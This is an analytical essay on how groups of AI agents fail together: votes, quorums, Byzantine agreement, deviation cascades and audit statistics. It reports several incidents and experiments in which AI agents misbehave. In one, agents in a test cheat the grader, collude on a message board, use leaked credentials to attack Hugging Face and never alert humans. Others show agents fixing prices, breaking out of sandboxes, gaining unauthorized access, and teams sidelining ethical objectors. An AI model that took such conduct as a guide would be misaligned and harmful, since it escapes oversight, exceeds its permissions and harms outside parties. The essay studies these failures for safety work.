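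Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, which gave each member of a group different facts, shows the same problem in a vote. Anthropic ran 400 discussions per model and counted a success only if a majority chose the right option. In a group of four, that takes three votes, which random voting would produce 31% of the time. Groups using the weaker models succeeded 17% to 36% of the time, which is about as bad as chance or worse. The facts that everyone knew pointed to the wrong option, so agents that relied on them were more likely to be wrong than right. Condorcet's second premise therefore failed, and adding more such agents would not have helped. In similar experiments with people, members often fail to mention what only they know, or give way once the others seem to agree.

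Telling agents to take lone dissenters more seriously would also make them more likely to believe a liar. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which often lied. The right response was to ignore the one scout that contradicted the others. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose well about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. A group needs a way to check a dissenter's facts, because it cannot tell an expert from a liar by counting the members on each side.

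### Harm from ordinary members

Averages and votes guard against a few unusual members, so they offer no protection when the typical member causes the harm. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents' constant requests swamped the system, which in one run accepted only about one in 20,000 of them.

An agent that wants its job to run has a reason to ask again soon, and no agent had to behave worse than the others for the queue to fail. Removing the most persistent agent would probably have changed little. Limiting every agent would have done more. For example, a limit of one request per minute would have replaced the 1,800 per minute (30 per second) that each agent's program sent. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that this depends on their instructions and on the model's willingness to cooperate. A limit in the queue's software does not depend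 on either.

A market can fail in the same way. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Customers can usually avoid one overpriced seller, but here they would have found the same price everywhere.

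### Two approvals out of three

An operator can often replace a worst-member structure with a threshold structure by requiring a *quorum*, a minimum number of approvals needed for an act to go ahead. Suppose the firm's software deletes part of the archive only if enough of three designated agents approve. Each agent wrongly approves a harmful deletion 1% of the time and wrongly refuses a useful one 1% of the time. The table shows how often the group makes each mistake.

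| Approvals needed | Harmful deletion goes ahead, independent errors | Harmful deletion goes ahead, a tenth of errors shared | Useful deletion blocked, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 3.0% |

Requiring two approvals cuts the risk of a harmful deletion from 1% with a single agent to 0.03%, or to 0.12% if a tenth of the errors have a common cause. With shared errors, a third approval hardly helps, because most of the remaining risk comes from events that mislead all three agents. It also raises the share of useful deletions blocked to about 3%. The quorum protects the archive only if no agent can bypass the software that enforces it, which is a series component like the voter.

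The best quorum depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Li and Hai estimated the models' error rates on half of their test items, used these to choose a threshold for each committee, and measured the losses on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by weighting mistakes by their harm, as if errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50, and taking the measured correlations into account reduced it further to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering which mistake was worse. A permanent deletion might need a strict quorum, while one agent should be enough to raise an alarm that a person can easily dismiss.

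Quorums also show how many members a group needs in order to withstand *f* deviants. The quorum must be at least *f* + 1, or the deviants could approve a harmful act by themselves. The *n* − *f* good members must also be able to reach the quorum without them, or the deviants could block everything. Together these conditions require

*n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

Three agents with a quorum of two can withstand one deviant. This count treats each member's vote as fixed, but a persistent minority may persuade others to join it.

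### Agreement without a trusted counter

The formula above assumes that one trusted program receives every vote. If the members can rely only on one another's messages, a deviant can tell different members different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates this with generals who surround a city and must agree whether to attack, although some may be traitors. Engineers now call a component *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way, including lying selectively.

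If one of three generals is a traitor, the loyal ones cannot guarantee that they will both obey a loyal commander and agree with each other. Suppose a commander orders the first of two lieutenants to attack, and the second lieutenant reports being told to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent conflicting orders. Because the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who was told to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

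A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order to the other two and then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, the other two versions are still correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision. In general, Lamport and colleagues prove that agreement in spite of *f* traitors is possible only if

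*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

A population of 1,000 could therefore withstand 333 deviants, compared with 499 if it had a trusted counter. The stricter limit disappears if nobody can forge or alter messages, for instance because each is securely signed. A lieutenant can then prove what the commander ordered, and the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. An operator of AI agents can often provide such signatures or a trusted counter, so the stricter limit matters most where agents belong to different owners.

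The theorem shows that a suitable procedure exists, but agents may not follow one. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 honest agents on a small Llama model to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. With two hostile agents added, well within the limit, the honest ones agreed in anywhere from 0% to 80% of runs, depending on the model's randomness setting. When software discarded the two highest and two lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them, agreement rose to 100%. But the hostile agents always pushed towards the extremes, and Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer one could escape the filter by staying within the honest range. Such a filter can protect an average of reported figures from one absurd value, but it can't reverse a payment an agent has already made.

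Even groups without a hostile member may fail to agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, ran 600 such games with honest agents on two small Qwen models, and only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of its games when the instructions did not mention hostile agents, but in 59.1% when they warned that some might be present. Groups that did include hostile agents rarely agreed on a wrong value, but they often ran out of time before agreeing.

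Stronger models can also stall on an ordinary task. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a professor's agent try to arrange a meeting with the agents of several teaching assistants. In a group chat with three assistants, honest agents booked the meeting in 90% of runs. When the researchers replaced one assistant's agent with one that answered promptly but always had an excuse, the success rate fell to 30% if the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and to zero if it ran on GPT-5.4. These rates are rough because each setting had only ten runs, but the drop is large.

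The GPT-5.4 agent often booked the meeting with the available assistants and then cancelled it after the objection. Opus often waited for the professor to decide and left the meeting unbooked. Nobody had told either agent how many assistants had to attend or who could postpone the meeting, so in practice one refusal was enough to stop it. Chugh and colleagues recommend that agents settle such rules in advance. A quorum would stop a single agent from blocking the meeting with excuses, but it would also let the meeting go ahead without an assistant who has a genuine conflict.

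## When one agent's deviation spreads to the others

A combining rule takes each member's behaviour as given, which works if the members act separately. If they read one another's messages or copy one another's choices, one deviant can lead others to deviate, so an outcome that requires hundreds of deviants may depend on the first few.

Take the firm's vote, which seemed safe because a wrong label needs 501 deviants among 1,000 instances. Now suppose that each deviant persuades R others on average, picked at random, and that they go on to do the same. If R is below 1, the spread dies out, and each original deviant leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) deviants in total. With R = 0.5 that makes two, and the vote is still safe. If R is above 1, the deviation can reach a large share *z* of the population, which a standard model of epidemics gives as the solution of

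*z* = 1 − e^(−R*z*).

With R = 2, *z* is about 80%, which is also the chance that a single deviant sets off a large outbreak. Since each job has one original deviant on average, the chance of a wrong majority is now about 55%, close to the 63% chance of a leak. The same voting rule has therefore lost most of its protective effect.

An operator can interrupt this kind of spread by limiting which agents can reach one another, but this would not help against a flaw that all copies share.

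### How 700 agents came to join one attack

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were initially taking a cybersecurity test in which an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken in the way the instructions required. Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues used about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages to reconstruct what happened next.

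On the evening of 8 July, one agent realised that other agents were using the same software repository and that it could leave messages there. In its first message, it asked for help with its task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part.

The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. OpenAI had no check on how they obtained the answers, but the agents believed the grader would look at this. Hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the check they expected, and some hoped that data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the grading worked.

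The attack grew out of a few posts. On 9 July the agent that had founded the board asked whether anyone had login credentials for Hugging Face. The next day another agent found working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to get data out of the company's servers, and a third agent confirmed it on the board. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. During this peak, 533 agents were active on the board, and about 700 joined the attack at some point.

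The rate of deviation therefore depends heavily on which agents one counts. Those 700 were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but more than half of those that ever used the board. Nearly all the agents on the board at its peak had joined in.

Removing the agent that founded the board would probably have achieved little, because any one of many other agents could have started one. Other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier. OpenAI had replaced the repository on 6 July, which erased the messages on a still older board, but new agents were communicating again two days later.

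It is harder to tell how much the agents influenced one another. About 95% of those involved ran on the same unreleased research model, and many had the same kind of impossible task, so they might have reacted alike without any persuasion. But the sudden rise in participation after a single result appeared on the board suggests that the posts mattered. What spread seems to have been mainly an opportunity. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning about the grader, 25 had received an assignment and 21 wanted to help their peers. (An AI model did this classification, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check it carefully.)

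Some agents put pressure on others. One had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, and then tried to delay the experiment. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent apparently went ahead. A single agent with a large computing budget sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, they found that nine had received work that could be traced back to that agent.

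Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that no agent of similar ability could have reached alone. The fact that a harmful task requires many agents is therefore weak protection if one agent can recruit the others.

### Nobody raised the alarm

If one report to a human would have been enough to stop the attack, then whether reporting stopped it depended on the population's best member. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that none did would have been about 6 in a million.

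None of the agents alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only between three and six that considered it. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Some instead posted their concerns on the message board, where the agents carrying out the attack could read them. Because the agents shared these reasons for not alerting a human, adding more agents would probably not have helped, but an easy way to contact a human, with instructions to use it, might have.

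Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. One declined because it considered the activity malicious, but its refusal did not stop any of the others.

One objection did work. An agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the plan. The objecting agent was apparently the one that had found and posted the credentials, so nobody could have predicted who would object by sorting the agents into good and bad.

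The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, which weakens these findings. About 5% of the agents involved ran on that model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Do groups stay tipped?

OpenAI's agents stopped before anyone could see whether they would have returned to their tasks on their own. Two experiments in 2026 tested something similar by adding agents that never change their position and then removing them.

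*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 50 agents choosing between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and stated its own. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and no facts to consider. The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from gun ownership to cats and dogs.

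Let *m* be the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. In nearly all cases, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed the curve

P(A) = ½ · (1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own preference for A. The group is in balance when

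*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

For example, with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 60% of the time. A group that starts evenly split settles with about 99% of its members on A. But if more than about 60% start on B, it settles with about 96% on B, against its members' preference. According to the model, 15 stubborn supporters of B would be enough to push 50 ordinary agents from A to B, and the 50 would stay there after the 15 left. If the agents chose A at least three times in four when they saw an even split, the group would always return to A.

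In the real groups, stubborn agents sometimes caused a lasting change and sometimes did not. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group running on Google's Gemma 3 27B, the group switched from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification" and did not switch back after those agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Gemma fell in the range where a group can get stuck for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for GPT-5-mini.

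The paper calls a stuck group misaligned, but in this experiment the word means only that the group holds the opposite view from the one it would reach from an even split. For many of the pairs, neither view is the safe or correct one. The main example also needed many outsiders, 35 for 50 members, although the paper reports that fewer than 10% can suffice in some cases.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, August 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Twelve agents running on Llama 3.1 8B chose whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. They met in random pairs and earned points for making the same choice as their partner. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some of the agents with attackers that always dismissed the alert.

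Magistrali and Shani used the behaviour before the attack to predict what would happen during it. They first measured g(*d*), the average probability that an agent dismisses an alert when *d* of its last five partners did so. If honest agents dismiss at a rate *m* and *k* of the N members are attackers, a remembered partner dismissed with probability

φ = (*k* + (N − *k*)*m*)/N.

The predicted rate is the value of *m* that reproduces itself:

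*m* = Σ C(5, *d*) · φ^*d* · (1 − φ)^(5 − *d*) · g(*d*), for *d* from 0 to 5.

On a borderline alert that honest groups dismissed about 53% of the time, the predictions were very close:

| Attackers among the 12 agents | Predicted dismissals by honest agents | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The method was less accurate on a second alert. By the end of the attack, the honest agents dismissed it 58% to 60% of the time, while the forecasts were 43% and 48%.

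When Magistrali and Shani replaced six attackers with honest agents, the dismissal rate for the first alert returned to about 53%, whether the attack had lasted five rounds or 30. But a group can still cross a threshold after its average recovers. The researchers also recorded when at least three quarters of the honest agents had dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. In four groups where they removed the attackers without replacing them, this state ended within nine rounds but returned in all four about 50 rounds after the removal. A small group whose members dismiss the alert about half the time can reach three quarters by chance, and one honest group did so without ever meeting an attacker.

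The two experiments differ in almost every part of their design:

| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 50 agents, on each of nine models | 12 agents, all on Llama 3.1 8B |
| What an agent sees | Everyone's current opinion | Its last five encounters |
| What it decides | Which opinion to support | How to handle a described alert |
| Reward for agreeing | None | Points for matching |
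| Temperature (randomness of the model's choices) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| After the attackers leave | Some groups stay tipped | The average returns |

The results are compatible because both follow from the same condition. A group can get stuck only if, at some level of support for an option, a rise of one percentage point in the others' support raises an agent's chance of choosing it by more than one point. In the May experiment, this response at its steepest equals β, which was above 1 wherever groups got stuck. Magistrali and Shani calculated that the response in their groups was at most 0.90, though the uncertainty range extends slightly above 1.

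The choice of model is a likely reason for the difference. Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck in the May experiment either, on the same pair of opinions where Gemma did. Temperature may also matter. Lowering it to 0.2 in Magistrali and Shani's calculation raises the limit to 1.19, which no longer rules out a second stable state. But they ran no groups at that temperature, and De Marzo and colleagues saw no significant change in agents' responses between 0.1 and 0.5. Running Gemma in the August design would help separate these explanations. Until then, it would be unwise to rely on groups of stronger models recovering, because De Marzo and colleagues found that they follow majorities more closely.

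Both experiments suggest that a firm preference offers protection. In another test, Magistrali and Shani gave the agents an explicit rule against dismissing an alert with a missing record. Six silent attackers left the dismissal rate at about 1%, and six that argued their case raised it only to 5%.

Letting honest agents explain their choices to one another cut the increase in dismissals during an attack from 14 percentage points to about 3. But it raised dismissals without an attack from 56% to 62%, and attacked groups reached the three-quarters mark slightly sooner on average.

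### Teams that do worse than one agent

Groups can also go wrong without an attacker. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. Ten were consulting assignments based on US enforcement actions, and two were software projects. In one consulting assignment, a regional bank wanted to increase its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending.

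Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. On the consulting assignments, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused the job more often, which explains part of the gap, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. An AI model assigned these scores, and human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found a gap.

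In the transcripts, colleagues ignored emails from agents that objected and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal went ahead without their concerns. An objector can act as a best member only if the others cannot work around it. Reviewers were not much help either. In one software project, an agent proposed a news recommender that promoted misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having developed a more balanced method itself.

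The effect varies between models. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consulting assignments and the sepsis project, but it was as large as before in the news project. The GPT models mostly showed no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics with or without a team.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers looked for the cause. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had either one agent or a manager with eight programmers build software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked it to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs below a limit that made this impossible. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the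 smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. (The teams' sepsis software also cost less to run, so calling it worse means accepting the single agent's priorities.)

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Each programmer worked on its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and fix the problem. In a statistical analysis, differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker on the news task, where it held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

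Testing the whole program is a best-member task, so nine agents should do it more reliably than one. Suppose a lone agent tests the program 80% of the time. A team of nine would test it less often than that only if each member's independent chance of testing it fell below about 16%. Working in a team must have made each agent much less likely to test the program.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the improvement to 32 points, slightly more than a single agent's advantage over the team. Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, which suggests that the lead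 was effective because the duty belonged to one agent. The experiment did not test the risk that a lead that can change any file could do damage alone.

### Can a combining rule describe a group that interacts?

A rule that starts from how each agent behaves alone cannot explain the sepsis result. All nine team members ran on a model that did well alone, so any ordinary rule for combining their behavior would predict a good result. A rule invented to predict a bad one would also have to change with the division of work, because naming a safety lead improved the result without changing the model. Finding that rule would require testing the team.

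The groups that got stuck are a harder case because the same 50 agents, with the same instructions and the same view of one another, could settle on either opinion depending on what had happened before. The group's opinion therefore can't be predicted from how its members behave in isolation alone.

The rules still hold for what agents actually do in the group. The shared result is still φ(y₁, …, yₙ), but each member's behaviour now depends on the others:

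yᵢ = fᵢ(the agent's own task, what it has seen of the others).

Testing an agent alone measures fᵢ only for the case where it sees nothing from other agents. To predict what a group will do, you also have to know how its members respond to one another, who can see whom, and where the group starts. Magistrali and Shani's g(*d*) measures the response. Operators may find it easier to change who can see whom. In the firm's vote, for example, they could have every instance commit to its label before it sees any of the others' messages, which would reduce R to zero for that vote.

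## What tests of typical behaviour can certify

An operator with thousands of agents can check only a sample of what they do. Most evidence about a population therefore comes from *typical-case audits*, tests that sample ordinary behaviour and report a rate or an average. The argument from a good audit to a safe population has three premises:

1. The tests show a low rate of deviant acts.
2. The tests resemble deployment.
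3. The shared result follows the rate.

If all three premises hold, the population is safe. The combining rule determines whether the third premise holds and how low the rate must be, and therefore how many tests are needed to establish the first premise. An average tracks the rate as long as each member's effect on it is limited. The chance of a leak also depends on the number of instances, so a rate of 0.1% is low for ten instances and high for 10,000. The second premise can fail under any combining rule, and running more tests of the same kind does not fix this problem.

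### Measuring an average

If *m* independent tests find deviant acts at a rate *p*, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*).

The margin is widest when *p* is one half. A margin of one percentage point at that value requires *m* = 9,604, so about 9,600 tests are enough to estimate any rate to within a point. The formula does not include the size of the population, just as an opinion poll with a given sample size is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

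Suppose the firm with 1,000 instances runs 9,600 tests and finds ten deviant acts, a rate of about 0.1%. The true rate probably lies between 0.05% and 0.19%. That estimate is precise enough for the firm to judge the quality of its output, which will be at most about 0.2% worse than with perfect conduct. But across the same range, the chance of the key leaking could be anywhere from 39% to 85%.

### The rule of three

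To certify that the key is safe, the firm needs tests without any failures. If the per-agent rate is *p*, the chance that *m* independent tests are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*m*. After *m* clean tests, the firm can reject at 95% confidence every rate that would make this chance less than 5%. What remains is

*p* < −ln(0.05)/*m* ≈ 3/*m*.

This is the *rule of three*. For example, 1,000 clean tests show that the rate is below about 0.3%.

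To keep the chance of any failure in *n* further uses under 5%, *p* has to be below about 0.051/*n*. Combining the two limits gives

*m* ≈ 58*n*.

The firm therefore needs about 58,000 clean tests before its 1,000 instances do one job, and about 58 million before a million uses of the key. Here *n* is the total number of uses, regardless of how many instances make them.

Other structures need far fewer tests. The expected number of deviants in a job is *np*, so at least *k* members can deviate in at most a share *np*/*k* of jobs. If it happened more often, those jobs alone would push the average above *np*. This limit, a case of Markov's inequality, holds however strongly the members' failures are correlated. With the rule of three, it gives the number of clean tests that keep the risk of harm under 5%:

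| Harm | Deviants needed | Tests for 1,000 instances | Tests for a million instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key leaks | 1 | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Any five members cause an accident | 5 | 12,000 | 12 million |
| The wrong label wins a vote | A majority | 120 | 120 |
| Nobody reports a forged invoice | All | 60 | 60 |

(The first row is slightly higher than 58*n* because it does not assume independence.)

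A small audit can therefore certify a single majority vote, even if the voters share all their errors. But if the firm takes a million votes and needs every result to be right, it needs about 120 million clean tests, because the outcome then depends on the worst vote.

### Even odds

The firm may prefer a direct answer to the question of how likely the next *n* uses are to go well. Bayesian statistics gives one, but it needs a starting belief about *p*. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before testing, the answer after *m* clean tests is

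P(*n* further clean uses) = ∫(1 − *p*)^(*m* + *n*) d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^*m* d*p* = (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If *m* and *n* are equal, the odds are about even. A 95% chance of success takes about 19*n* clean tests. This is fewer than 58*n* because the rule of three asks for a low risk even at the worst rate that the tests leave open.

A clean record gives little assurance to an operator that expands quickly. If it completes 1,000 uses without a failure and then runs 10,000 more, the formula gives only a 9% chance that none of the 10,000 will fail.

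Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for software that runs continuously. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). They were writing about systems such as aircraft controls, for which a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer without prior beliefs would need to see a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of another billion. Even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years.

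In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

AI agents are easier to test than aircraft controls in that testers can cover a long period of use more quickly. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible when a system rarely receives an input and each test runs quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing fall to 16 days. An agent that does one job a day is closer to this case, and OpenAI has run tens of thousands of agents on a single test, so a large company could run 58,000 tests. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*,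 likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

Someone also has to decide whether each test was clean, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the test. If the check overlooks half of all deviant acts, the rule of three gives 6/*m* instead of 3/*m*.

### Where stronger beliefs come from

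A uniform prior is pessimistic for AI models, since it implies an average failure rate of 50% before any testing. An operator can start from a more optimistic prior, but the conclusion then depends on that prior.

The firm earlier guessed that its model's rate was 0.01% with a probability of 90% and 0.91% with a probability of 10%. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability of the higher rate falls from 10% to about 1 in 76,000. But the firm still faces a 9.5% chance of a leak, and this figure comes from its assumption that a good model has a rate of 0.01%, which 1,000 tests can hardly check. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example, in which someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

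A developer's record with earlier models is one source of such beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, the observer should expect the eleventh to be safe with probability 92%, provided that it resembles the others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its current ones are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. It also draws on an alignment assessment and knowledge of how the company trained the models, which can support more confidence than a count of past successes. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, though not dramatically.

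The firm could also test two safeguards separately. To keep the risk of a leak under 5% in 1,000 uses, it could show that the model attempts a leak in less than 0.5% of uses and that a filter misses less than 1% of attempts. This takes roughly 600 clean tests of the model and 300 of the filter, instead of 58,000. But multiplying the two rates again assumes that the filter misses leaks at random. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish such independence at the very low failure rates that matter for aircraft, because measuring how often the safeguards fail together takes as many tests as measuring the overall risk directly.

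Retraining a model after a failure is also risky. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the system. Confidence in a repaired program has to come mostly from a long run without failures after the repair. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

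### A published rate of 3.1%

Published failure rates for AI models often come from tests that try to provoke failures. In one of Anthropic's tests from November 2026, agents worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

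The figures support a comparison between models under temptation. A drop from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement, but a gap between 3.1% and 3.3% would mean little unless each model had been tested on about 60,000 scenarios. The test also shows that Mythos 5.2 still sometimes exhibits the tested behaviour, so an operator should not rely on a weak sandbox to contain it.

It would be a mistake to put 3.1% into the at-least-one formula for ordinary work. With 1,000 tasks, the formula gives 31 expected violations and practical certainty of at least one. But this treats every ordinary task as if it offered the same temptation as the test. The correct calculation weights each kind of context by how often it occurs:

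rate in deployment = Σ (share of context *c*) · (rate in context *c*).

Engineers call these shares the *operational profile*. Suppose the model breaks out only when it meets a temptation like those in the test. The chance of a violation in 1,000 tasks is then 0.3% if one real task in 10,000 contains such a temptation, and 27% if one in 100 does. The test result is 3.1% in both cases, so it can't show which share is closer to the truth. The rate per temptation could also be higher than 3.1% in real work, which may contain stronger temptations than the testers thought of.

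By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the previous version, reports that monitoring found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This is closer to a deployment rate, but a completion is a single model response, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task. If it produced 100 and the unwanted actions were spread evenly, up to 1% of tasks could contain one.

A rate of 3.1% of scenarios can also arise in two ways. The model might have a 3.1% chance of breaking out in every scenario, or it might always break out in about one scenario in 32 and never in the others. Suppose an operator gives the same randomly chosen scenario to 1,000 instances. In the first case, at least one is practically certain to break out, but a majority almost certainly won't. In the second, either all of them break out or none do, so the chance that at least one breaks out and the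 chance that a majority does are both 3.1%. Running each scenario many times would distinguish the two cases.

### One set of weights

An optimist can answer that counting agents makes the problem look larger than it is. If a firm hires 1,000 people, interviewing ten of them reveals little about whether an eleventh is dishonest, because each person has a different character. But if it starts 1,000 copies of a model, every copy begins with the weights that the auditors tested, so on this view no copy can have a flaw that the tested copy lacked.

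The auditors can also study that one set of weights far more closely than any employer can study an employee. They can run it thousands of times, replay the same situation with one detail changed, and examine its internal activity. Each result and each repair applies to every copy. Repeated runs measure the effect of random word choices, so the main thing left to investigate is variation in context. A firm can reduce that variation by giving its agents a narrow job, standard documents and few tools.

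This reply correctly points out that a population of identical copies need not contain any bad members, so the presence of a few criminals in any million people is no reason to expect a few bad agents in a million. The reply also explains how 9,600 tests can describe the typical behaviour of a million agents.

If a flaw appears only in certain contexts, auditors have to sample many contexts, because testing the same one 1,000 times provides little more information than testing it once. Suppose the model always leaks the key when a document contains a particular kind of instruction, and one document in 100,000 contains it. An audit of 10,000 random documents has only a 9.5% chance of including such a document, but agents that process a million documents will encounter about ten.

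In the chemical safety experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues, GPT-5-mini completed 90 runs without a failure, which put the upper end of the estimate for its failure rate at 3.6%. But those runs covered only nine substances. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the same results put the upper end at 34%. Even if the failure rate were 3.6%, the chance of at least one failure would reach one half after 19 further substances.

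Anthropic's *Risk Report* distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a model's behaviour, from misalignment that depends on context. This distinction fits the optimist's reply. Ordinary tests are well suited to finding pervasive misalignment. The report rates the expected harm from unknown severe cases of context-dependent misalignment as low, but lists as a limitation that these cases may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

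### Contexts that the tests leave out

Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use. They note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found four, or about one in 120 million. All four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

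A random sample of ten million of those transcripts would have had a 92% chance of missing all four incidents. An earlier search had already found three in about 141,000 transcripts, chosen because Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity test. The rate in that group was about one in 47,000, more than 2,000 times the overall rate. The lower rate should reassure an operator who uses agents to sort documents, but the higher rate is more relevant to one who gives them hacking tasks.

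Even the higher figure may be too low for some settings. In the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. This protects outsiders, but tests without internet access can't show what an agent does when it can reach real people.

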